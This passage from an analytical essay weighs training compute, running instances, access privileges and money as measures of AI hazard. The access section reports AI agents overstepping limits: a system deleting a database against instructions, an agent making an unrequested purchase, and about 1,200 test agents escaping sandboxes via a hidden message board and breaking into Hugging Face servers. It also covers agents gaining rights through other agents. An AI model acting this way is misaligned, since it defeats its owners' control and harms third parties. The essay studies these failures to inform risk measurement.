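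Prices also fall because chips improve and companies compete. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in chip performance per dollar at 49 per cent a year. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a factor of about 8.7 for everything else, including smaller models, better software and thinner profit margins.

Estimates for training compute itself are rarer. The LessWrong forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute needed to match an earlier model could be falling 60-fold a year. A commenter points out that the data leave out proprietary models with no good compute estimates.

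Because these estimates vary, it makes sense to try several rates. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 FLOP after 12 ÷ log₁₀(r) months. The table uses the price estimates as possible values of r, to show what would happen if training compute fell as quickly as prices.

| Yearly fall | Time for 10^26 FLOP to become 10^25 | FLOP needed after two years for what now takes 10^25 |
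|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Zhu's price index) | 38 months | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues' lower figure) | 17 months | 4 × 10^23 |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 11 months | 5.9 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold (LessWrong post) | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^21 |

At the 13-fold rate, the compute needed for a capability would fall from just above the American threshold to below the European one in less than a year. Even at the slowest rate, this would take just over three years, which is a short time for a law.

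A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold for it to mark the same capability. Erben and colleagues instead recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP, because they want to catch the 10 to 20 most advanced models and the compute used for those is growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, far more than a small office could examine closely.

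A hazard inventory needs a compute threshold with a fixed meaning. Raising the threshold to keep up with the most advanced models is also a reasonable aim, but the threshold then identifies the largest models of the year without measuring how much harm any of them could do.

### Compute and the four tests

Training compute is relatively easy to count in advance. Disputes over how to count distillation and synthetic data could make an eightfold difference to the total, but a regulator could settle them by writing a clear rule.

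Training compute can also be limited by choice, although the choice is mostly the developer's. The warehouse company could pick a model that took less compute to train, but it can't reduce the training compute of the model it already has, whereas it could sell half its ammonium nitrate.

Training compute passes the fixed-stock test only in a literal sense. The number of operations that went into a finished model can't grow during an accident, but those operations are over before the system starts work, so an accident can't release them or use them up. If the developer deleted every copy of the warehouse system's model, its training compute would still be 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Training compute affects what a system can do, but the loss in an accident depends on what the system has access to.

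A system's abilities can change even if its training compute stays the same. An agent with internet access could send a hard problem to a more capable model, whose training compute is not included in the agent's own figure.

A defender of training compute might argue that it sets an indirect ceiling on harm, because compute limits capability and capability limits the harm a system can do. The argument fails if either step is false.

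Compute limits capability if training methods stay the same. Setting a firm limit would require knowing the most capability that any method could extract from a given number of FLOP, and no known law fixes that maximum the way chemistry fixes the energy in a kilogram of propane. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, the warehouse system's model would perform like one trained with 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP, well above every threshold now in law.

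The link between capability and harm is even weaker. Suppose the warehouse company switched to a model trained with a thousandth of the compute. The new model would probably be worse at forecasting demand and more likely to mismanage the ventilation, and the store would still hold 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some risks fall as models become more accurate and robust, but they think nobody has the data to say whether that effect outweighs the added danger of greater capability. If using less compute can make an accident more likely without making it smaller, compute doesn't set an upper limit on accidents of this kind.

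The reply is stronger for harms that require skill. A model that can't write working code won't break into another company's computers by itself, so for now low training compute rules out some ways of causing harm. The damage from a break-in still depends on what those computers control.

Training compute is therefore a proxy, and it is a cruder one for accidents than for deliberate misuse because it doesn't change with what the company connects the model to or how many copies it runs.

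## Number of running instances

Unlike training compute, the number of running instances describes the system in use, and the system's owner can change this number. Instances are harder to count than they seem, partly because people mean different things by "instance", "agent" and "digital worker".

### What counts as one

Calling an instance a "copy" of a model is slightly misleading. A computer usually keeps one set of the model's parameters in memory and shares it among many sessions, each with its own record of the task so far. The warehouse system's fifty instances could be fifty sessions on one machine.

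An agent may use several sessions. If the warehouse's purchasing agent starts five helpers to compare suppliers, the manager who gave it the job sees one agent, but the computer is running six sessions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, doesn't choose between the competing definitions of an agent. A count of agents therefore means little unless the definition is given with it.

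Another option is to count the work done in a day, usually as the number of people needed to do the same amount. An owner can't lower this figure by replacing ten slow sessions with one fast one that does the same work. But the figure measures output, and most output is harmless.

### How many a computer can run

To produce a token, a chip reads the model's active parameters from memory and does arithmetic with them. Reading is slow, so it pays to serve many sessions with each read. But every session also needs memory of its own for the model's notes on the text so far, which engineers call the key-value cache. The notes grow as the task goes on. This gives a rough limit:

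sessions = (total memory − memory for the parameters) ÷ memory per session

Suppose the warehouse system's model has a trillion parameters, of which 200 billion are active for any one token. At one byte each, the full trillion take up 1,000 gigabytes of memory. If the computer has 2,000 gigabytes and each session needs 20, the remaining memory holds 50 sessions. If the tasks become twice as long, each session needs 40 gigabytes and only 25 fit. If the model is instead half the size and sessions still need 20 gigabytes, 75 fit.

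The limit is soft because operators can move a waiting session's notes to slower memory and bring them back later. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, includes these transfers in its tests of agent traffic, along with long sessions, frequent tool use and bursts of helper agents.

The same computer can run a few sessions quickly or many slowly, because sessions that share chips slow one another down. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays recordings of real coding agents to find the most agents a system can run at once within set targets for speed and response time. It reports the result as agents per megawatt of power. Its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* also plots each system's total output against the speed of a single request as a curve, and anyone who wants a single number of agents has to pick a point on it.

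The number of agents a given set of chips can run also depends on the task, so no single rate converts chips into agents. According to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), conversational agents and agents that operate a computer can differ substantially in how much arithmetic they need per unit of memory.

### Counting by tokens

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy, meaning the number of people who would match its models' output on tasks the models could already do. The method was a division:

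digital workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens per worker per day

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. The first used computing capacity. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough for around 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5, its main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second used message volume. ChatGPT probably sent 4 billion messages a day, which makes 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter for outside software that calls the model brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates to get 19 trillion.

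The number of tokens equivalent to a human worker's output is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But a token from GPT-5 may not be as useful as a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also used a study of software tasks with known human completion times by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do an hour's worth of human work.

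| How to measure a worker's day | Tokens per worker per day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 79 million |
| GPT-5's tokens for a day of tasks, lowest | 800,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5's tokens for a day of tasks, highest | 8 million | 2.4 million |

The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that range is about 750 times the bottom, which makes the estimate too imprecise for emergency planning.

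Some earlier estimates don't count tokens and instead divide a company's computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it performs 8.6 × 10^19 in a day, so 10^25 FLOP would match a day's output from about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million. The correct ratio is 60 or 70, depending on the rounding. Part of that gap comes from comparing brains that run all day with workers who stop after eight hours. If the brains also ran for eight hours, the same computing power would match about 350,000 of them, a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate.

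### Counting by memory chips

A year later, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarised a new estimate by Epoch AI that started from hardware and covered the whole industry. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI used projected shipments of this memory for 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 could be made. It then multiplied that number by the number of agents, or continuously running sessions of a model, that each chip could run at once.

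With the most capable models, the agents could work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times an employee's 40, so this would take about 33 to 167 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same chips could run around 1.9 billion agents, which would match the hours of 8 billion employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

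Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the figure of nearly 2 billion as the upper bound. It is between 11 and 57 times the figure for the most capable models, and only the software differs between the two. A ceiling on instances would have to assume the model that needs the least compute but could still do the harm in question, and nobody can specify that model in general.

Li and Bye also point out that slow construction of data centres could delay the chips' arrival, and that agents work faster than people but with varying quality. Companies also won't use every chip to run agents for customers. For a conservative estimate of revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20 per cent of the computing power goes to paid work, which reduces the number of top-tier agents working for customers to between 7 and 33 million.

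The two estimates, 7 million and hundreds of millions a year later, differ in scope and unit, so the gap between them is not a measure of growth. The earlier one covers only OpenAI and is measured in work, while the later one covers all the chips that three years of memory shipments would allow and is measured in hours. Both describe what the hardware could support rather than what it is running today.

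### Why operations per second mislead

People usually compare AI chips by how many operations they perform per second. Epoch AI, for instance, counts a company's chips in "H100-equivalents", based on each chip's peak speed for one-byte numbers. For an H100, that peak is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, twice its speed with the more precise numbers common in training.

This leaves out memory, which can limit the number of instances more than computing speed does. Suppose the warehouse system's model runs on sixteen H100s. It needs 4 × 10^11 operations per token, two for each active parameter. If the chips reach 10 per cent of their peak, which is within the range Epoch AI assumed in 2025, together they produce 8,000 tokens a second, enough for 160 instances at 50 tokens a second each. But each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen have 1,280. The parameters take up 1,000, and the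 other 280 leave room for 14 instances.

More memory can therefore add instances without increasing speed. If the warehouse company's computer had 3,000 gigabytes instead of 2,000, the space left after loading the parameters would double, and 100 instances would fit instead of 50. Real gains can be smaller. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* compares two Nvidia chips, the B200 and the B300, under a load that included 384 simultaneous agent sessions. The B300 has 50 per cent more memory and handled some extra work, but the two chips performed about the same relative to their cost.

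In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and how fast chips exchange data. ("Inference" means running a model rather than training it.) In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales figures and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power in one-byte operations grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, which a regulator who tracked only operations per second would have missed.

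Better software also raises the number of instances a company can run. The Decoder reports that Nvidia got 2.7 times the performance from the same hardware through software alone. With that gain, a company running fifty instances could run 135 on the same chips.

### Chips as the fixed stock

The number of running instances fails the fixed-stock test because it can grow quickly. A new session starts in seconds if a chip has room for it, a rented computer takes minutes, and an agent with the right permissions can start helpers without asking anyone. Of the things that determine how many instances can run, the supply of chips is closest to a fixed stock such as a tank of chlorine. A factory takes months to make a chip, so the world's supply can't grow noticeably during an accident that lasts hours or days.

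Deciding whose hardware to count is harder. The warehouse company's own computer has room for fifty instances, but the system could run far more with a cloud account. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their computing capacity from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). An inventory of chips would set a ceiling on the number of instances only if it included every chip that the system could rent or break into.

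That total is much larger than any one company's share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million. If thieves copied a model's parameters, its developer's share of the world's chips would no longer limit the number of instances.

A shortage of chips would make it slightly harder for a system to run more copies of itself. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If so, fewer chips would be idle and available for new copies, although anyone willing to pay more than the current users could still get some.

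An owner can easily count its running instances, because its software lists the sessions in progress. But that list shows only current use, and New Jersey's rule for chemicals was to treat a half-full tank as full. By the same reasoning, the warehouse company should count the instances its chips and cloud account would allow, even if it has told staff never to run more than fifty.

Outsiders can estimate the count, though with less certainty. OpenAI disclosed that its computing used 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales figures to convert that into a number of chips, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million, which is within that interval. The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's power capacity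 at about three quarters of its own, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025.

Some owners also hide their chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

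Reducing the number of instances is simple. The warehouse company could run ten instead of fifty and accept slower work. Disconnecting its cloud account would do more to limit how many could ever run at once.

### Limits on chip holdings

Some campaigners want governments to control chips directly. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns against building superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement. Member countries would register their AI chips and keep any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a facility open to monitoring. The agreement would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, far below current legal thresholds.

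The threshold of 16 H100s is sensible for its main aim, which is to prevent new and more capable models, because 16 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak training speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. It is much weaker as a limit on running instances. A cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could run 14 instances of the warehouse system's model, including one that controls the ventilation.

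Most of the chips are in few enough places that monitoring them is conceivable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. An agreement between those two countries would therefore cover most of it, apart from smuggled or concealed chips. A limit in H100-equivalents would still leave a loophole if the conversion used operations per second, because a country could switch to newer chips that have more memory and run more instances within the same limit.

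Nuclear inspectors use a comparable number. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms, which allows for losses during manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6. Inspectors design their checks to detect that much missing material before anyone could turn it into a weapon.

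The mass of a plutonium stock is a useful measure because a chain reaction needs a minimum mass. Eight grams cannot explode, and 80 kilograms is enough for about ten bombs of ordinary design, so the mass can be used to estimate how many weapons the stock could produce. A clever designer can make a bomb with less plutonium, but there is still a physical minimum.

Chips have no critical mass, because if the model fits in memory, fifteen H100s can do anything seventeen can, only slightly more slowly. Improved software also lets the same chips do more each year. A threshold for chips therefore has to be based on a judgement about how much delay is enough, or how many small owners an inspectorate is able to visit.

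### One instance or a million

If a news service runs a million instances that can each only summarise one article, and they all fail, the result is a million bad summaries. At the warehouse, a single instance could switch off the ventilation in the ammonium nitrate store. Because the store can explode only once, the other 49 instances would not make an explosion any larger.

The number of instances is therefore a multiplier. It matters most when each instance harms different people and all the instances share a fault, which is likely because they run on the same parameters. They resemble the eight propane tanks with identical valves, except that instances of one model are identical by default rather than because somebody chose to make them so.

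In a tax-advice service where each instance handles ten customers an hour, an update might make every instance give the wrong advice. If the company takes eight hours to notice and stop the service, 1,000 instances will have misadvised 80,000 people, while a single instance would have misadvised 80. The single instance would need 8,000 hours, or about eleven months, to reach 80,000.

Here the number of instances does help to set a limit:

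greatest harm = instances × actions per hour × hours until someone stops them × greatest harm per action

The limit is only as reliable as its least certain term. The company can count its instances, prevent new ones from starting and restrict how fast they work. But the hours until someone stops them depend on staff who may be asleep, and the greatest harm per action depends on what the instances have permission to do. For example, if one wrong answer could bankrupt a customer, 80,000 bankruptcies would still be possible even with a limit on the number of instances.

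Multiplying the harm from one instance by the number of instances also assumes that each causes harm independently, but agents can cooperate. METR counted about 700 OpenAI agents that joined one large break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. If a group can do something that none of its members could do alone, multiplying underestimates the harm.

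## Access privileges

Access privileges are a more promising candidate than training compute or the number of instances, because the most harm one action can do depends largely on what the system has access to. Most companies already keep lists of who may open which files and use which machines, and they can start counting from those lists.

### Able and allowed

"Access" covers both what a system is technically able to use and what it has permission to do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, separate the two. A system's "affordances" are the resources and opportunities around it that it could use to affect the world, such as an internet connection or a way to run programs. Its "permissions" are the actions it is authorised to take with them. On a social media site, for example, a system may be able to read posts but have no permission to publish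 any. Another system may have permission to publish but no connection to the site, so it can't publish until it is given one.

Telling a system not to do something is different from withholding permission. Stix and colleagues mention an AI system that deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code, and Operator, an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Both systems were technically able to take these actions, and only their instructions ruled them out. An inventory should ignore such instructions, just as New Jersey ignores an operator's rule against filling a tank past halfway.

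Deciding whether to count affordances or permissions is harder. If the warehouse system's computer shares a network with the password-protected payroll server, payroll belongs on the list of affordances but not on the list of permissions. The list of permissions is accurate only if the password keeps the system out. Some affordances also let a system gain others. Stix and colleagues note that a system that can create cloud accounts and manage passwords could give itself more computing power or raise its own privileges.

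### Counting and weighting permissions

The simplest measure is the number of resources an account can read, change or approve. Anyone with an administrator's login can produce this number in minutes, but access to the canteen menu counts the same as access to the ventilation controls.

One improvement is to weight each permission. The warehouse company could score each permission from 1 to 5 for both sensitivity (how much is at stake) and how hard a mistake is to undo, and multiply the two scores.

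| Permission | Sensitivity | Difficulty of undoing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the stock records | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off the ventilation | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Approve an order | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Read the staff records | 4 | 5 | 20 |

The staff records score highest because nobody can retrieve a leaked copy. The ventilation scores only 5 because anyone can switch a fan back on, but nobody can undo an ammonium nitrate explosion that happens while the fans are off. If the company scores the worst result of switching the fans off, instead of the action itself, the ventilation gets 25. This requires estimating the maximum damage for each resource, which Williams and Yampolskiy found hard to predict.

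Adding up the scores can also mislead, because many harmless permissions can outscore one dangerous one. Twenty-six permissions as harmless as reading the stock records would total 26, slightly more than the score for controlling the ventilation. The total is a proxy, useful for deciding which accounts to review first.

A permission can also allow much more than its name suggests. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, gives the example of an agent with permission to read email. The agent could summarise meeting notes, or it could collect password reset links, which could open other accounts.

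### Reach through another agent

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) gives two more reasons why a list of permissions understates what an agent can reach. An agent that cannot open sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access to it. Agents can also influence one another, so what one can bring about depends partly on what the others are allowed to do.

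Suppose the warehouse company has a purchasing agent with three permissions. It can read the stock records, read the suppliers' price list and write to a queue where staff and agents post requests. An access agent reads the queue and decides who gets which role. A role is the set of permissions that goes with a job. The company's other roles give access to 46 resources: 12 forklifts, 9 building controls (including the ventilation), 14 accounts and 11 staff files.

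| What the count includes | Resources |
|---|---|
| The purchasing agent's own permissions | 3 |
| The access agent's permissions as well | 4 |
| Everything the access agent can open by approving a role change | 50 |

The access agent adds only one resource to the count, the list of roles, because the queue is already included. But if the purchasing agent posts a plausible request for the building role and the access agent approves it, the purchasing agent can switch off the ventilation without either agent exceeding its permissions. A reviewer who checked each list separately would have found a harmless purchasing agent and an access agent that can't operate any machine.

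People make the same mistake when they approve access for coworkers. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems might persuade people to grant the systems more access.

### Distance across an organisation

Parisel's theory is an attempt to measure this kind of reach. It starts with a tree that has the whole organisation at the top, at depth 0. Divisions are at depth 1, their departments at depth 2, and so on down to individual files, queues and machines.

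Each item in the tree can carry a label that records whether the item involves approving access or using it, and whether confidentiality, integrity (protection from improper changes) or both are at risk. Items inherit the labels of everything above them. Parisel converts the labels into a multiplier between 1 and 2. Ordinary access gets 1.2, for example, and access that puts confidentiality or integrity at risk gets 1.75.

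The distance between two actions depends on the smallest part of the organisation that contains both of their resources:

distance = multiplier ÷ 2^(2 × depth of the smallest shared part + 1)

If the two resources have different multipliers, the formula uses the larger. Parisel calls the result a "compositional blast radius", although a blast radius more often means the records, accounts, systems or money that a system's actions can affect. His worked example, a company with finance, engineering and legal departments, gives these distances:

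| Smallest part containing both resources | Depth | Distance with a multiplier of 1.75 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company | 0 | 0.875 |
| Operations, which includes finance and engineering | 1 | 0.219 |
| Finance | 2 | 0.055 |
| One team within finance | 3 | 0.014 |

Each step up the tree multiplies the distance by four. The sensitivity multiplier can at most double it, a limit Parisel chose so that sensitivity could never outweigh a difference in level.

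He then draws a graph of which agents can influence which. An arrow runs from one agent to another if they can communicate directly, or if the first can write to something that the second reads. The distance between their permissions must also reach a threshold the company chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through a chain.

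In the worked example, one agent's own permissions are at most 0.055 apart. Including the permissions of an agent it can influence raises this figure to 0.219. Both agents stay below Parisel's per-agent limit of 0.5, but his analysis still flags them because one can approve access that the other uses. It also flags an agent that can shape the evidence another agent uses to decide whether to approve the first agent's request.

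The purchasing and access agents are a harder case. Suppose the request queue and the list of roles both belong to the computer department, at depth 2 in the warehouse company's tree. Parisel's multiplier for approvals that affect both confidentiality and integrity is 1.5, so the greatest distance between what the purchasing agent writes and what the access agent reads is 1.5 ÷ 32, or 0.047. This is below the threshold of 0.219 in his example, so the graph has no arrow between the two agents and omits the route to 46 resources. If the agents can also message each other directly, the formula compares all their permissions, including the stock records in another division, which raises the distance to 0.75 and adds the arrow. A lower threshold would also add an arrow for the queue, but it would add arrows for many harmless links too.

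Parisel says that the distance measures span across an organisation rather than severity. Reading a file and deleting it are at distance zero because they involve the same file. At the warehouse, the ventilation controls and the stock records are both in the operations division, so they are 0.219 apart. The canteen menu is in the office division, and it is 0.6 from the stock records even with the multiplier for ordinary access. An agent that can see the menu and the stock records therefore has a wider span than one that can see the stock records and switch off the ventilation. Parisel's labels also leave out physical safety and financial loss, and he lists both gaps as limitations.

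### Can an agent ever gain a given right?

If agents can gain new rights during an accident, a count of their rights made beforehand can become outdated. Computer scientists studied a closely related question in the 1970s, when many users shared the same machines.

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) represented permissions as a table. Each row is a user or a running program, each column is a file or another resource, and each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that resource. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, takes simple steps such as adding a right or creating a file. In one example, Sam creates a file called Data and gives Joe the right to read it.

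They then asked whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it. They proved that no procedure can answer this question for every system of permissions.

The proof shows that a table of rights can work as a computer. Harrison and colleagues designed commands that make the table imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each user in the table stands for one square of the tape, and that user's rights record the symbol written there. The table leaks a particular right exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can predict, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach that state. A procedure that could always predict leaks would make that prediction possible, so it cannot exist.

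Harrison and colleagues noted that an engineer may still be able to show that a particular system is safe, and that procedures may exist for whole classes of systems. If nobody can create new users or files, a computer can always determine whether the system is safe, though this probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the table. They also found a procedure for systems in which each command takes only one step, but considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a faulty assumption in a proof about the one-step case.

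The 1976 result means that the permissions on a current list don't limit which ones agents could gain later, and that no method can calculate for every system how far the list could grow. An owner could still get an upper limit by assuming that every agent will eventually gain every right. At the warehouse company, all fifty instances would then be counted as having access to everything, which may be true but doesn't help anyone compare them.

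Shi and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents. They imagine an agent instructed to simulate a Turing machine and to attempt a forbidden deletion only if the machine stops. Predicting whether this agent will break the rules is as hard as predicting whether the machine will stop. This is a sound reason not to rely on predictions of an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show that permissions fail, because the computer can block the deletion without anyone knowing in advance whether the agent will attempt it.

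### Rules simple enough to check

*A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) showed that the question becomes easy to answer if the rules are simple enough. Its take-grant model draws users and resources as points and rights as arrows between them. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) uses four rules. A user with a "take" right over something can take any rights it holds, and a user with a "grant" right can pass rights to it. Users can also create new points and remove rights.

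If every point is an active user, a user can gain any right held by someone connected to them by a chain of take or grant arrows, whichever way the arrows point. Suppose the purchasing agent can grant rights to the access agent but can't take any from it. The purchasing agent creates a shared folder and grants the access agent the right to put things in it. If the access agent puts its right over the forklifts in the folder, the purchasing agent can take that right from the folder.

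The rules for points that can't act, such as files, are more complicated, but the check is still fast. The time it takes grows in proportion to the number of points and arrows.

Under these rules, a permission count can pass the fixed-stock test if the owner counts every right to an existing resource that an agent could ever gain, assuming everyone cooperates. No sequence of allowed moves can add to that total, because it already includes the result of every such sequence. For example, if the access agent could give its rights over all 46 other resources to the purchasing agent, the purchasing agent's count would have included those rights from the first day.

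Assuming that everyone cooperates may seem too pessimistic. Snyder also worked out the smallest number of users who would have to cooperate, and the conditions for stealing a right when nobody who already has it grants it away. Those results are reassuring if the users are people with different interests, but if five agents would have to cooperate and all run on the same model, one fault or misleading message might affect all of them.

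This certainty requires every change of rights to follow the four rules. Real systems have approval procedures, temporary passwords and exceptions that may not fit the rules. They also have programming errors, and an agent that exploits one gains access that the rules don't allow.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest evidence so far that an agent can gain access no one granted it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers that OpenAI intended to isolate from one another and from the internet.

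Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI*, a report published by METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face were among them. To use the board, agents needed only the minimal permissions that let them install software packages.

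According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data, and other agents later gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the message board appeared. The company says the incident didn't affect customer data or its products.

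A count of permissions beforehand would have found only a handful of resources for each agent, none of them at Hugging Face. Adding up 1,200 lists wouldn't have helped if they all contained the same few resources. Parisel's method might have connected the agents to one another, but a tree of OpenAI's resources would not have included another company's servers. The agents had affordances, in Stix and colleagues' sense of the term, that nobody had listed.

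The incident is a poor guide to how often this happens. The agents were running with reduced safeguards on tasks that required them to break into software, and some of those tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with an ordinary task, such as ordering fertiliser, has less reason to look for ways around its restrictions. The figures are also approximate, because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and their data missed a small part of the activity. But one clear case is enough to show that an agent's access can exceed its listed permissions, and both accounts agree that these agents went far beyond theirs.

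OpenAI responded by building more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access, among other changes. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Permissions and the four tests

If enforcement is perfect and no agent can gain a new right, a list of permissions limits what the system can do directly, whatever goes wrong. But the list can't be used to put an upper limit on the harm unless someone knows the worst that could result from access to each resource. Control of the ventilation is one of the warehouse company's fifty permissions, and removing the other 49 would not make an explosion any smaller. A permission count therefore needs a figure for the worst harm each permission could lead to, much as a tonnage needs a count of the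 people within range.

Access privileges fail the fixed-stock test in practice because rights can spread through approvals, other agents and software errors. The take-grant model accounts for approvals and other agents if they follow its rules, but it can't account for errors.

Direct permissions are easy to count in advance. Counting what an agent could reach through others takes more work. Parisel's method compares each agent's permissions with those of every other agent. For fifty agents with twenty permissions each, that is 50 × 49 × 20 × 20, or 980,000 comparisons, which a laptop can make in moments. Finding everything that belongs in the tree is harder.

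Access privileges do best on the last test, because an owner can remove them. Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, giving each user only the permissions the job requires. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, show how this might work for an AI assistant that handles classified notes. They list ten permissions it would plausibly need to carry out any of three wrong responses to an analyst's request. Removing two of them, the rights to mark and to summarise unlabelled lines in the notes, blocks all three responses and still allows the correct one.

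Removing other permissions would reduce the system's usefulness more. The warehouse company bought the system to run the warehouse, which it can't do without any permissions. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to lead owners to grant broader access as AI systems become more capable.

### Physical separation

A defender of access as a measure could reply that the failures so far all involve software barriers, and that a physical gap would restore the limit. If the ventilation runs on a timer with no network connection, no approval, stolen password or programming error lets an agent send it a command, just as none would let an agent turn a valve that has no motor.

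The reply is a good one, and it means the owner should assume that the system can reach everything on its side of the gap, whatever its permissions. The inventory is then everything on that side, much as American chemical rules count the whole contents of the largest vessel. Dividing a network into physically separate parts reduces the inventory, just as dividing a stock among well-spaced tanks does.

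The difficulty is that companies often install an agent to connect systems. The assistant in Pistillo and colleagues' example has access to the American government's unclassified, secret and top secret networks, so it links them even if nothing else does. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) deals with a similar danger in ordinary computer networks. Even if each computer has passed its own security review, an attacker might move secret data across several of them without defeating any that is strong enough to protect the data alone. The paper gives a fast method for finding such routes, but the method requires a complete map of the connections.

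A gap also has to block every route, including physical ones. With the ventilation on a timer, the warehouse system could no longer switch off the fans, but it could still send a forklift into the store.

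## Money under the system's control

Money is easier to add up than permissions, and it also measures one kind of harm: direct loss, which is money lost through the system's own payments, trades and contracts. If an agent holds $500 and can't get more, its owner's direct loss is at most $500. Direct loss doesn't include any harm the agent does with what it buys.

"Controlled money" can mean several different sums, and some of them don't limit even the direct loss.

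### Five kinds of sum

A prepaid balance is money that the owner has already put into an account or digital wallet for the system to spend.

The effect of a spending limit depends on whether it applies to each order or to the total over a period. Under a limit of $20,000 per order, a system can still spend more than $20,000 in a month by placing several orders, which a limit of $20,000 per month would prevent.

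A credit line is the most a lender will advance. It caps the debt to that lender, apart from interest and fees, but the owner can end up owing money they don't have.

A market position is the value of the shares or other assets that a system holds or owes. Someone who buys shares with their own money can lose only what they paid, but someone who owes shares can lose much more.

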